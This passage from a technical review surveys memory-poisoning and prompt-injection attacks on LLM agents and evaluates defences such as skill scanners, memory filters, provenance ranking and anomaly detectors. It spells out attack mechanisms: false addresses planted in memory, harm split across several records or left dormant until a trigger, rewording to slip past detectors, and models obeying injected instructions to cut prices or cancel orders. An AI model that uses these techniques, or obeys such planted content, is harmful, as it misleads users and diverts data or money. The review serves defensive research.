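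Some of these conditions occur in practice. An assistant's memory is empty when a company installs it, and it has no entries about a new supplier for some time after that. Many companies also let agents do routine work without approval. Using an older model can raise the success rate, but it can also lower it, because the model may be too weak to carry out the attacker's plan.

### The MINJA replication

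Dong and colleagues tested MINJA, their attack on shared memory, on agents that started with four records or none. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues published a replication, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, which measured how much starting with so few records had helped the attack.

Sunil and colleagues tested an attack on a health-records agent whose users share one memory. The attacker wanted the agent to use patient B's data when asked how long patient A's last stay in intensive care was. The researchers generated 50 versions of a false explanation linking the two patients. In the basic test, the memory was empty, the attacker made two requests, and the agent could retrieve up to three records. The researchers then asked about patient A without any such explanation.

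The second test started with six correct records in the memory. Four were general health questions, and two were other questions about patient A.

| Model | Memory at the start | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six correct records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six correct records | 99.95% | 0% |

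The 62% success rate on GPT-4o-mini with an empty memory is close to the 57% that Dong and colleagues found for patient swaps on GPT-4. The replication therefore reproduced the original result before showing that a small change was enough to undo it.

Sunil and colleagues attribute this to the agent choosing records by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. The final question named only patient A. The correct records about A were short and named only A, whereas the malicious ones also named B and so needed more edits to match the question. Doubling the attacker's requests from two to four made no significant difference because the new records had the same disadvantage.

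Retrieving more records brought the attack partly back:

| Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

These tests used six correct records and four attack requests, so a limit of ten would have put the whole memory in the context if it held nothing else. At that limit, malicious records reached GPT-4o-mini's context every time, but the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory had started empty. Correct records therefore seem to protect an agent both by taking places in the context that malicious records could fill and by giving the model good examples to copy. Sunil and colleagues think the good examples explain Llama's score of zero.

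The injection column seems to measure retrieval for GPT-4o-mini and storage for Llama. Sunil and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's 26.67% to malicious records losing their places in the context, and Llama's 99.95% to the agent accepting nearly all the malicious records into memory.

The number of trials is also unclear. A rate of 62% could mean 31 successes in 50 trials, but no number of successes in 50 gives 6.67%. The smallest test that could produce that rate is 15 trials with one success. In that case, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 30%, still about half the original 62%.

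The replication covers one pair of patients and one question. Both models were small models from 2024. Many agents search by meaning instead of edit distance, and the malicious records might rank higher in such a search.

Sunil and colleagues' attacker also did not adapt to the new conditions. It used two or four questions per pair, whereas Dong and colleagues' attacker used 10 or 15 and shortened them until no explanation was left. The shortened example in Sunil and colleagues' paper still mentions patient B. Edit distance penalises this leftover text, so an attacker who expected competing records would have had good reason to remove it.

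The attack's difficulty depends less on the total number of records in memory than on how many correct ones resemble the target question. Dong and colleagues' test supports this, since adding unrelated requests weakened the attack on patient records but barely affected the one on shopping. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital's memory, with millions of records, would make the attack very difficult, but a patient admitted yesterday would have few correct records to compete with a false one.

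### When realistic conditions do not stop an attack

In the GhostWriter experiments, agents with existing memory designs acted on the malicious content about 60% of the time, even though their memories were filled. Those memories covered only 32 events, but that is more than the six records that were enough to stop MINJA.

The type of false entry may explain the difference. A MINJA record has to compete with correct examples of the same task. If the assistant retrieves a false notice that Anna has changed her address alongside her old address, it can still use the new one, because the notice gives it a reason to ignore the older entry. Correct memories may therefore offer less protection against a false update than against a false example.

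Making a memory system more selective does not necessarily stop an attack. *MemPoison* is designed to survive the rewriting step in selective memory systems and reports success rates of up to 95%. That is a best case, but it shows what an attacker can gain by preparing for a particular design. MPBench's overall success rates on two agents with default settings were about 5% and 43%, so results under "realistic conditions" can still vary widely.

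An attack developed in a simulation can work on a deployed system. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections by trying one, watching the response and revising it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how GPT-Red developed its attack in a simulation and then used it on an AI-run vending machine in daily use at OpenAI's office. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of one item to $0.50, list an expensive item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Few outside attackers would have a simulation of their target or as much computing power as OpenAI.

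Benchmarks can also make an agent look safer than it is. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticises common ones for simple user tasks, a lack of tasks that change as the agent works, and a lack of helpful instructions. If the documents in a test never contain a useful instruction, such as a genuine note on how to file an invoice, an agent can ignore every instruction it reads without lowering its score, whereas a company's assistant has to follow some of them to do its job.

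*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that agents in existing benchmarks can usually choose their next step from the user's request alone, so attackers can use fixed templates without adapting to what the agent finds. Four of the five benchmarks it examined also judge success by strict pass-or-fail matching, which can miss an attack that succeeds in an unexpected way.

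*AgentDrift* (2026) cites a study in which a simple filter reduced attack success to zero on four public benchmarks. That study's researchers concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening. A score of zero on such a benchmark may reflect weak attacks more than a secure agent.

### How well do current models resist injected text?

The "obeyed" factor has fallen sharply in recent models, at least in developers' own tests. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models scored so well on common robustness tests that the tests were no longer useful. The results below are hard to compare because the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

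The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the Claude figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety-testing document that a developer publishes with a model. The first GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from Help Net Security, and the second from The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed or counted | Attack success |
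|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, product safeguards on | Probably a rate per attempt | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same scenarios, safeguards off | Probably a rate per attempt | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Test by Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct injections | Rate per attempt | 0.05% |
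| GPT-5.6 Sol | "Stronger" injections | Rate per injection | About 3.8% |

(No whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives 3.7%, which is why the browser results are probably rates per attempt.)

The browser result of zero applies to Opus 5 with the product's safeguards. Without them, the model failed 3.7% of the time, and a company that connects it to its own software may not have those safeguards. The older Claude Sonnet 5 failed 0.93% of the time without safeguards, so a more capable model is not always more resistant.

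Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it included. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic also warns that in some circumstances Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate was measured against an attacker that OpenAI used in the model's training, so it shows how well the model learned to resist that attacker. A new kind of attack could succeed more often. GPT-Red had earlier succeeded in 84% of unfamiliar scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers, so a low success rate for human testers does not guarantee a low rate for an automated attacker.

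Direct injections are also less relevant to the office assistant than indirect ones, which reach it through e-mails and documents. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites October figures from OpenAI in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded in 2.87% of tests, nearly 300 times as often as direct ones, though some of that gap may be because the two tests were not equally hard.

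Cisco tested 15 models from five developers and found that single prompts gave a poor picture of what a persistent attacker could do. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports results for 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations:

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
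| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its conversation rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco's testers typed their attacks directly to the models and could see the replies, whereas a stranger who e-mails the office assistant cannot. The study is therefore better evidence about attackers who keep trying over a conversation than about attacks hidden in documents.

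A low success rate for immediate injection also doesn't mean that attacks through memory will rarely succeed, as Li and colleagues' delayed attacks showed. To find out whether a planted address would affect a later session, a company needs to include that session in its test.

### From one attempt to many

A success rate per attempt can be small and still leave a company exposed, because an e-mail costs almost nothing to send. If each attempt has the invented 1.62% chance from earlier, and all attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

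1 − (1 − 0.0162)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80, or about 80%

Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose the final factor of 0.2 means that one company in five has no working block and the other four stop every attempt. The average chance of success per attempt is still 1.62%, but at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at the unprotected company. A company picked at random would therefore have about a 20% risk of a successful attack over 100 attempts.

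Real attempts are also not independent of one another. Single attempts with malicious skills succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 46.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in five would succeed about 95% of the time. When Schmotz and colleagues tried placing the malicious instruction in five places in the skill, the figure was only 66.7%. The two tests differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the model repeatedly resisted some instructions and repeatedly followed others.

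Other effects raise the risk. An attacker can learn from each failure, as GPT-Red does, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. One stored entry can also influence many later tasks without the attacker sending another e-mail. But 100 similar messages may lead someone to block the sender.

The risk also depends on whether the attacker sends 100 e-mails to one company or one e-mail to each of 100 companies. In the second case, each company's risk is 1.6%, but the attacker can expect an average of 1.6 successes. That could be worthwhile for a criminal who doesn't mind which company is the victim.

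### How many defences have researchers tested?

The last factor, the chance that nothing blocks the attack, has the least evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues extracted 452 defences from their 98 sources, and 660 pairs in which a source explicitly linked a defence to an attack. They then checked whether anyone had tested the defence in each pair against the attack.

| Result for the pair | Pairs | Share of all 660 |
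|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 382 | 57.9% |
| Tested, limited protection | 139 | 21.1% |
| Tested, partial protection | 107 | 16.2% |
| Tested, strong protection | 32 | 4.8% |

"Strong" means the defence dealt with the attack's core mechanism and the attack rarely succeeded under the test conditions. "Partial" means a useful reduction with important gaps, and "limited" means the protection was weak, brittle or dependent on many assumptions. Of the 278 pairs researchers had tested, 11.5% were strong and half were limited.

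An untested defence may still work. The 32 strong results hold only for the attacks tested, and an attacker who knows the defence may find a way round it. The pairs are also not independent, because one paper can supply several.

The coding also adds uncertainty. Before the two coders reconciled their lists, one had recorded 412 defences and the other 218, with 172 in common. The review measured agreement on these shared records with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for the type, status, origin and target of a defence, compared with 0.75 for the class of attack. The coders chose the same target for only 41% of defences.

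None of the published scores covers the ratings of strong, partial and limited, which require at least as much judgement. Different coders might have reached a number well above or below 32. The finding that most pairs are untested is probably more reliable, because checking whether a paper contains a test is easier than rating its result.

Most of the 452 defences address the early steps of an attack, with 247 trying to keep malicious content out and 141 trying to detect it. Only 48 limit the damage after the agent has accepted the content, and 16 deal with repair or recovery. A company that discovers a false address in its assistant's memory would therefore find little in this research on what else to check.

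Chu notes that most studies also fail to report how often a defence blocks legitimate work. In Chu's example, a defence stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. At that rate, an office that handled 1,000 genuine messages a day would have to check 400 of them by hand, and staff would probably turn the defence off. Chu also criticises researchers for testing agents one at a time when the threat involves several, and for using attackers who never adapt.

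### What an attack study should report

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims include the versions of the model and its surrounding software, the agent's permissions, the computing budget and the exact boundary between trusted and untrusted content. Truong-Le and colleagues propose a standard format that also separates how an attack arrives, where it enters, what activates it and what harm it does. The weaknesses in the experiments above suggest a few more requirements. To be useful to a company with a working assistant, a study of an attack should report:

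- what the attacker knows and can reach, and how the malicious content got into the system
- which models, software, tools and permissions the agents had, and which steps needed a person's approval
- how much the memory or document store already held, including how many entries competed with the malicious one
- the success rate at every step, with the number of trials behind it and the point from which the researchers counted
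- how often the harmful result occurred in the outside world, and how often it occurred without an attack
- how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could revise the attack between them
- which defences were running, whether the attacker knew about them, and how much legitimate work they blocked
- for a multi-agent system, which agents the attack reached and which of them could carry out the harmful action

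Torres and colleagues meet more of these requirements than most studies do. They describe what the attacker can do, fill the agents' memories before the attack, report storage, retrieval and activation separately, and measure how well the agents work with a defence on. They acknowledge that their simulated week may not represent real office work and that their attacker did not know about the defence.

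No published study can supply every factor for a particular company. The chance that a malicious email is delivered depends on the company's mail filter, and the chance that the attack is blocked depends partly on what staff see when the assistant asks for approval. The company can measure both by sending harmless test messages through its own system.

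## How much do filters, scanners and source checks stop?

A company can check outside content at three points before the office assistant acts on it. It can scan a skill, tool or package before anyone installs it, review a memory before the assistant saves it, and review documents and memories after a search finds them but before the model reads them. The last check has more information, because it can compare a memory with the employee's request, but it has to run on every request, which slows down every answer.

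Each of these checks has a detection rate, which is the share of malicious items it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags. Judging a check takes both rates, because a check that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate but would also flag every harmless item.

### Scanning skills before installation

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, built a scanner that intercepts skills on their way to a coding agent. It works in three steps:

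1. SkillGate compares the skill's text with 530 patterns that are common in attacks, such as a command that reads stored login keys. A skill that matches none of them passes.
2. If something matches, SkillGate sends the matching passages and the text around them to a language model, which labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious.
3. Depending on the label and the model's confidence, SkillGate allows the skill, warns the user, holds the skill for a person to review, or blocks it.

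Sending the model only excerpts reduces computation. About two thirds of the skills tested never needed the model, and the average check took 0.8 seconds.

Yang and colleagues tested SkillGate on 1,500 harmless skills from public collections and 150 malicious ones written by hand. They also tested two other scanners, ClawVet and Cisco's SkillScanner, each at the settings that worked best on these skills. Every method that relied on a language model used GPT-5.4-mini.

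| Method | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% |
| SkillGate's patterns without the model | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| The model reading every skill in full | 80.4% | 1.8% |
| ClawVet (patterns only) | 89.3% | 50.4% |
| SkillScanner (fixed rules) | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| SkillScanner with the model | 18.0% | 0.7% |

Patterns alone raise many false alarms because harmless skills also mention passwords and network commands. Using the model to check the flagged skills cut the number of harmless ones flagged from 406 to an average of 17, but the model also wrongly cleared about 20 malicious skills. Another 15 malicious skills matched no pattern, so they were never passed to the model.

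SkillGate may do worse on other collections of skills. It flagged 97.2% of malicious skills in the data that Yang and colleagues used to choose its settings, about 20 percentage points more than in the main test. Three runs on the same skills produced 7, 24 and 20 false alarms, possibly because the provider updated the model between runs.

### Running a skill to see what it does

A static scanner reads a skill's files without running them. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) disguised real malicious skills, and the disguised versions got past most static scanners.

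SkillDetonate, built by the same researchers, has an agent use the skill in an isolated sandbox, where the skill can do no real damage. It records which files the skill opens, which programs the skill starts and what the skill sends over the network. It also marks sensitive data, such as passwords, and tracks that data through files, programs and the agent's context. SkillDetonate flags the skill if marked data is sent to an untrusted destination.

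The markers help distinguish theft from ordinary work, since many harmless skills also read private files or use the network. Removing them raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 16% but barely changed the detection rate.

SkillDetonate flagged 96.7% of synthetic attacks and 87.3% of real malicious skills. The second figure covers only skills that the paper calls executable, so SkillDetonate may catch a smaller share of all real malicious skills. Its false-alarm rate was 2%, measured on the synthetic benchmark rather than in the test on real skills. That benchmark may have included only 50 harmless skills, each tested in three versions, since the published false-alarm rates for individual versions are all multiples of 2%. If so, 2% means three false alarms in 150 tests, and the true rate could plausibly be close to 6%.

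When SkillDetonate missed a real attack, it was usually because the attack did not run in the sandbox. The most common reason was that the agent did not follow the malicious instruction, so there was nothing to observe. A different agent on an employee's computer might follow it. In other cases, the attacker's server had shut down or the test ran out of time. A skill could also behave well whenever it detects a sandbox, as ordinary malware has long done.

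Running a skill takes about two and a half minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. That is reasonable for a company that installs a few skills a month but slow for a marketplace with hundreds of thousands.

### Why most alerts can be false

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common malicious skills are. Suppose a marketplace scans 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner with an 87% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate produces:

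100 × 0.87 = 87 correct alerts

9,900 × 0.02 = 198 false alerts

Only 87 of the 285 alerts are correct, or about 31%. If 30 of the 10,000 skills were malicious, close to the 0.3% that one survey of public skills found in May 2026, about 26 alerts would be correct and 199 would be false, so only 12% would be correct.

SkillGate's published results look better partly because 9% of the skills in its test were malicious. In that test, 87.5% of its alerts were correct. If 1% of skills were malicious, about 41% of its alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

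A marketplace could also combine the two scanners. The last two rows below assume that the scanners' errors are independent, which is optimistic because both rely on a model to interpret the skill and may miss some of the same attacks.

| Rule for flagging a skill | Malicious skills flagged, of 100 | Harmless skills flagged, of 9,900 | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate flags it | 87 | 198 | 31% |
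| SkillGate flags it | 77 | 112 | 41% |
| Both flag it | 67 | 2 | 97% |
| Either flags it | 97 | 308 | 24% |

A marketplace that blocks skills automatically might require both scanners to agree, even though a third of malicious skills would then get through. A company that installs ten skills a month can review any skill that either scanner flags. With a false-alarm rate of about 3%, that means roughly one unnecessary review every three months.

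### Filtering text before it becomes a memory

Many companies already run filters that look for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on harmless content and on attacks from their memory benchmark, MPBench. They separated attacks with a recognisable signal, such as a command to remember something or a claim repeated many times, from attacks that look like ordinary information. The second group includes false facts, invented records of past tasks and harmful steps in a new skill. They also retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory attacks.

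| Filter | Detected, recognisable signal | Detected, ordinary-looking | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

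PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for injections, did best without retraining. DataFilter flagged harmless content more often than attacks.

Retraining helped some filters, although Dash and colleagues conclude that it brought no meaningful improvement. It cut CommandSans's false alarms from 45% to 9% and more than doubled PIGuard's detection of ordinary-looking attacks, but every filter still missed more than half of those attacks.

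Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with the e-mails from their GhostWriter attack. PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, detected 85% of the e-mails that contained orders but only 6% of those that contained false facts or polite requests. A notice that Anna has a new address would belong to the second group. DataFilter detected no e-mails in either group.

### What a filter cannot tell from the text

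*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested very simple false memories on 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an assistant has to answer from a long history of conversations. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the false memory gives the number as 15. The exchanges contained no commands, and nobody adjusted them to make retrieval more likely.

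The memory system, Aegis, screens every new entry in four stages: a format check, a search for passwords and other secrets, rules for spotting injections, and, in some cases, a language model check. It blocked none of the 360 false memories. They made up only 1.2% of the stored text, but the share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

The full version of Aegis, which uses a language model, detected 83.2% of the indirect prompt injections in a separate test, so it is not a weak filter by the usual standards. Its false-alarm rate was 3.5% on harmless sentences that contain suspicious words. The paper pairs the 83.2% with a lower false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate comes from a version without the language model, and that version detected 62.0% of the injections.

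Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would not have helped, because nothing in the text shows that 15 is the wrong number. This applies to any filter that sees only the new text, but not to one that can compare the new entry with older memories or ask the user. His company makes Aegis, so he has little reason to exaggerate its failures, but more reason to favour it in comparisons with other filters.

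### Judging a memory by its source and purpose

Torres and colleagues designed a defence called AM-Sentry that also considers where a possible memory came from and what it could do. Its saving policy has three settings:

- The basic setting asks a model whether the memory is likely to be useful later.
- The middle setting asks a model to score the memory's origin, reliability, type and usefulness from 0 to 1, and then applies two formulas.
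- The strict setting asks a model to complete a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the content could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first.

The middle setting saves a memory if its value is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6:

value = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

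Suppose a stranger's e-mail gives a false address for Anna. An untrusted e-mail scores 0.2 for origin, and contact information scores 0.1 for type. If the model rates the address as essential but unreliable, its value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and its risk is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so AM-Sentry saves it. An instruction from the same sender scores 1 for type, which gives a risk of 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it. The formula assigns very little risk to contact details, although a false address is enough to divert a contract. The strict setting checks directly whether the content could redirect messages.

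Torres and colleagues tested the policies on GhostWriter e-mails that stated facts or made polite requests, which were the hardest to detect. They compared AM-Sentry with A-MAC, an existing policy based only on usefulness. To measure how much the policies impaired ordinary work, they asked the agents about events from the simulated working week. The last column shows results for one memory design, A-Mem.

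| Saving policy | Malicious memories saved | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 98% | Baseline |
| A-MAC | 84% on average | Little change, but GPT-5.4-mini made fewer correct tool calls |
| AM-Sentry, basic | From about 80% with DeepSeek to nearly all with Gemini | Llama also rejected many genuine memories |
| AM-Sentry, middle | 70–84% with Gemini, as low as 71% with GPT-5.4-mini | Sometimes better than with no policy |
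| AM-Sentry, strict | 15% on average with the three commercial models, 77% with Llama | Answer scores fell by up to about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Only the strict setting greatly reduced the number of malicious memories, and it needed a capable model. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models, could not apply the checklist reliably. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, so other values might work better.

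### Harm spread over several memories

A check on each new memory can also fail when the harm depends on other memories or on a later event. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this with *MemPoison*, a benchmark of 1,227 cases in three categories. An attack described earlier has the same name.

In the simplest kind of attack, a single record contains false information, such as a new address for a company's server. In the second kind, the attacker spreads the claim over several records. For example, one might list two company servers, another might include a claim that the newer one is faster, and a third might contain its address. Each looks harmless, but an agent that retrieves all three may send data to the attacker's server. In the third kind, a record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the monthly financial report.

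Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten models and counted how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. The consistency check and the judge model review a record before the agent saves it. The source check gives less weight to unreliable sources when the agent searches its memory. The combined defence uses checks at both stages.

| Defence | Single record | Spread over several records | Dormant until a trigger |
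|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Source check | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combination | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check cut attacks that used a single record by about 90%, but those spread over several records by only 56%. The check would have to reject statements that look ordinary by themselves to stop the multi-record attacks when the records are written. Blocking one of the records at retrieval can be enough to stop such an attack, which may explain why the source check did so much better on these than on single-record attacks.

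Gao and colleagues say that checks made when a record is written also miss dormant records, but their results support this less clearly. The judge model reduced dormant attacks by 75%, slightly more than the 73% for single records. Their example of a dormant record tells the agent to copy the financial report to an outside address, which a judge can recognise as suspicious without waiting for the report. A dormant record containing only a plausible fact would presumably be harder to catch.

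The combination lowered the attack's overall success rate from 62.6% to 10.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks answered correctly fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%. The ordinary tasks leave out the attacker's update, so they do not directly measure how often the defence would reject a similar but true update. Without a defence, newer models were no safer. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 66.9% of the time, the highest rate of the ten models, compared with 54.7% for the older GPT-4o.

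### Checking memories before the model reads them

A check at retrieval can catch a false memory that an earlier check missed. AM-Sentry's optional retrieval screen asks a model to remove memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions from an untrusted source, make outside claims that nobody can verify, or contradict a trusted source.

Adding the screen to the strict saving policy brought GhostWriter's overall success below 12% with each of the three commercial models. With Llama, where the saving policy alone had let through 77% of the malicious memories, success fell to 20%. The screen also brought the basic and middle policies to about the same level, so it made up for much of what the basic policy missed. Answer scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for some models, and correct tool use changed little.

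A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, compares the records an agent retrieves from similar tasks and treats one as suspicious if it leads to a different line of reasoning from the rest. It is suited to detecting attacks such as MINJA, which plant records with false reasoning. It needs most of the retrieved records to be correct, so it would help less when a memory is nearly empty. Torres and colleagues point out that it does not work for stored facts, which have no line of reasoning to compare. For example, a person's new address would differ from their old one whether or not it was genuine.

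### Ranking memories by their source

Another option is to keep every memory but rank those from trusted sources higher. Aegis does this with provenance, a record of where each memory came from. If we leave out some smaller terms, a memory's score is:

score = a × similarity + b × trust

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for outside content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The default weights are a = 0.60 and b = 0.15. Karunanidhi also tried a stronger setting of a = 0.45 and b = 0.35.

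On average, his false memories scored 0.32 higher for similarity than the genuine ones, because they reused the wording of the questions. The similarity scores in the table are invented, but they have the same gap.

| Memory | Similarity | Score, default weights | Score, stronger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own, on a related subject | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False, from outside | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
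| Genuine, from outside, perfect match | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

With the default weights, the false memory ranks above the user's own. The stronger weights move it below the user's, but they also lower the ranking of the genuine memory from an outside source, even though that memory matches the question perfectly.

Karunanidhi's experiments had the same result:

| What the memory contained | Source ranking | Questions answered correctly |
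|---|---|---|
| No false memories | n/a | 85.0% |
| False memories | Off | 30.0% |
| False memories | Default | 31.7% |
| False memories | Stronger | 47.5% |
| False memories and harmless outside content | Off | 31.7% |
| False memories and harmless outside content | Stronger | 70.0% |
| Correct answers labelled as outside content, no false memories | Off | 85.8% |
| Correct answers labelled as outside content, no false memories | Stronger | 4.2% |

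The default setting gave almost no protection. The rise to 70% overstates the benefit of the stronger setting, because the added outside content never contained the answer and removing it also reduced distraction. In the last row, the assistant retrieved no memories that contained a correct answer. It usually said it did not know, which is safer than a wrong answer but makes the memory useless.

The last test is an extreme case, but an office assistant could face similar conditions. Much of what the assistant needs to remember arrives by e-mail from customers and suppliers, so the stronger setting could hide a supplier's real delivery date along with a stranger's false one.

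Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work for a system with this kind of score. He tested only two weights, so the conclusion rests mainly on arithmetic. A weight strong enough to overcome an advantage of 0.32 also hides any genuine outside memory that lacks such an advantage. He suggests limiting how many outside memories can enter the context at once, which would admit some without letting them dominate it, but he has not built or tested this.

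Any such ranking also needs correct labels. Karunanidhi cites the researcher Yedidel Louck, who argues that an attacker can get outside content relabelled as trusted by having the agent summarise it. If the office assistant labels the mail-reading agent's summaries as internal, the ranking will treat a stranger's claim as the company's own.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and redesigns the attack to get past it. The two tests can give very different results. For example, a marking symbol stopped every attempt at Lee and Tiwari's original self-copying attack, but their rewritten version usually got past it.

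Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). *Cloak and Detonate* cites their 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Most of the defences in this section have faced only fixed attacks:

| Defence | Attacks in the test | Attacker adapted to this defence? |
|---|---|---|
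| SkillGate | 150 malicious skills written by hand | No |
| SkillDetonate | Synthetic and real malicious skills, some disguised | No, the disguises targeted static scanners |
| AM-Sentry | GhostWriter, by the same researchers | No |
| Prompt-injection filters | MPBench | No |
| Defences in the *MemPoison* benchmark | 1,227 fixed cases | No |
| Aegis | Simple false statements | No |
| MEMSAD | Three published attacks and reworded versions | Yes |

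The evidence that a defence works on new attacks is weakest for SkillDetonate and AM-Sentry, because the same researchers designed each defence and the attack or disguise it had to stop. SkillDetonate's results on real malicious skills are a partial exception, because criminals wrote those skills. MPBench tested the prompt-injection filters on attacks they were not designed for, so their low scores are little evidence of how well they stop ordinary injections.

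Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, considered an attacker who knows the defence from the start. MEMSAD relies on the fact that a planted memory has to resemble a future question, or the agent will not retrieve it. In its simplest form, it compares each new entry with recent questions and flags the entry if its highest similarity is unusual:

highest similarity > μ + κσ

Here, μ is the average of this score for harmless memories, σ is how much the score usually varies, and κ sets how strict the check is. If μ is 0.4, σ is 0.1 and κ is 2, the check flags any memory that scores above 0.6.

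An attacker can make the entry less similar to the questions to get past the check, but this also makes retrieval less likely. Gowda proves that this trade-off holds for gradual changes to the entry's vector, but an attacker changes words, which move the vector in jumps. In the experiments, combined defences detected every attack in its original form with no false alarms, yet some reworded attacks escaped detection and were almost as easy to retrieve as before.

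MEMSAD might catch false statements like Karunanidhi's, which reuse the question's wording, but it could also flag useful memories for the same reason. For example, a memory containing Anna's genuine new address would resemble later questions about how to reach her.

Fixed tests still show how well a defence stops attackers who do not adapt. Nearly all the malicious skills that Koi found on ClawHub shared one fake prerequisite, so a scanner that recognised it could have stopped them. Attackers may adapt once many people use a scanner. Yang and colleagues have published SkillGate's code and all 530 of its patterns, so an attacker can test a skill against them before uploading it.

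## How much do permissions, isolation and fixed control flow stop?

No filter catches every false memory or malicious skill, so a company also has to limit the damage from those that get through. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a human delegate whom the company only partly trusts. The company gives such a person limited authority and plans how to recover if something goes wrong.

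| Control | Step of the attack it can block | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The harmful action, after an agent has obeyed | Misuse of permissions the task needs |
| Sandbox and network limits | Damage and data theft by code that is already running | Data sent through a permitted service |
| Signed and pinned versions | Delivery of a changed component | A component that was malicious from the start |
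| Separate memories | Retrieval of a false entry by other users or agents | A false entry in the victim's own memory |
| Human approval | The last step before the action | A plausible request that someone approves by habit |
| Fixed plan | New actions suggested by outside text | False data in an action the plan already contains |
| Rollback and new credentials | Further harm after discovery | Harm already done |

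Chu argues that a control on one part of a system cannot detect an attack confined to another part, which is a reason to use several controls. For example, giving each employee a separate memory would stop one employee from using MINJA against another, but it would not stop a malicious package.

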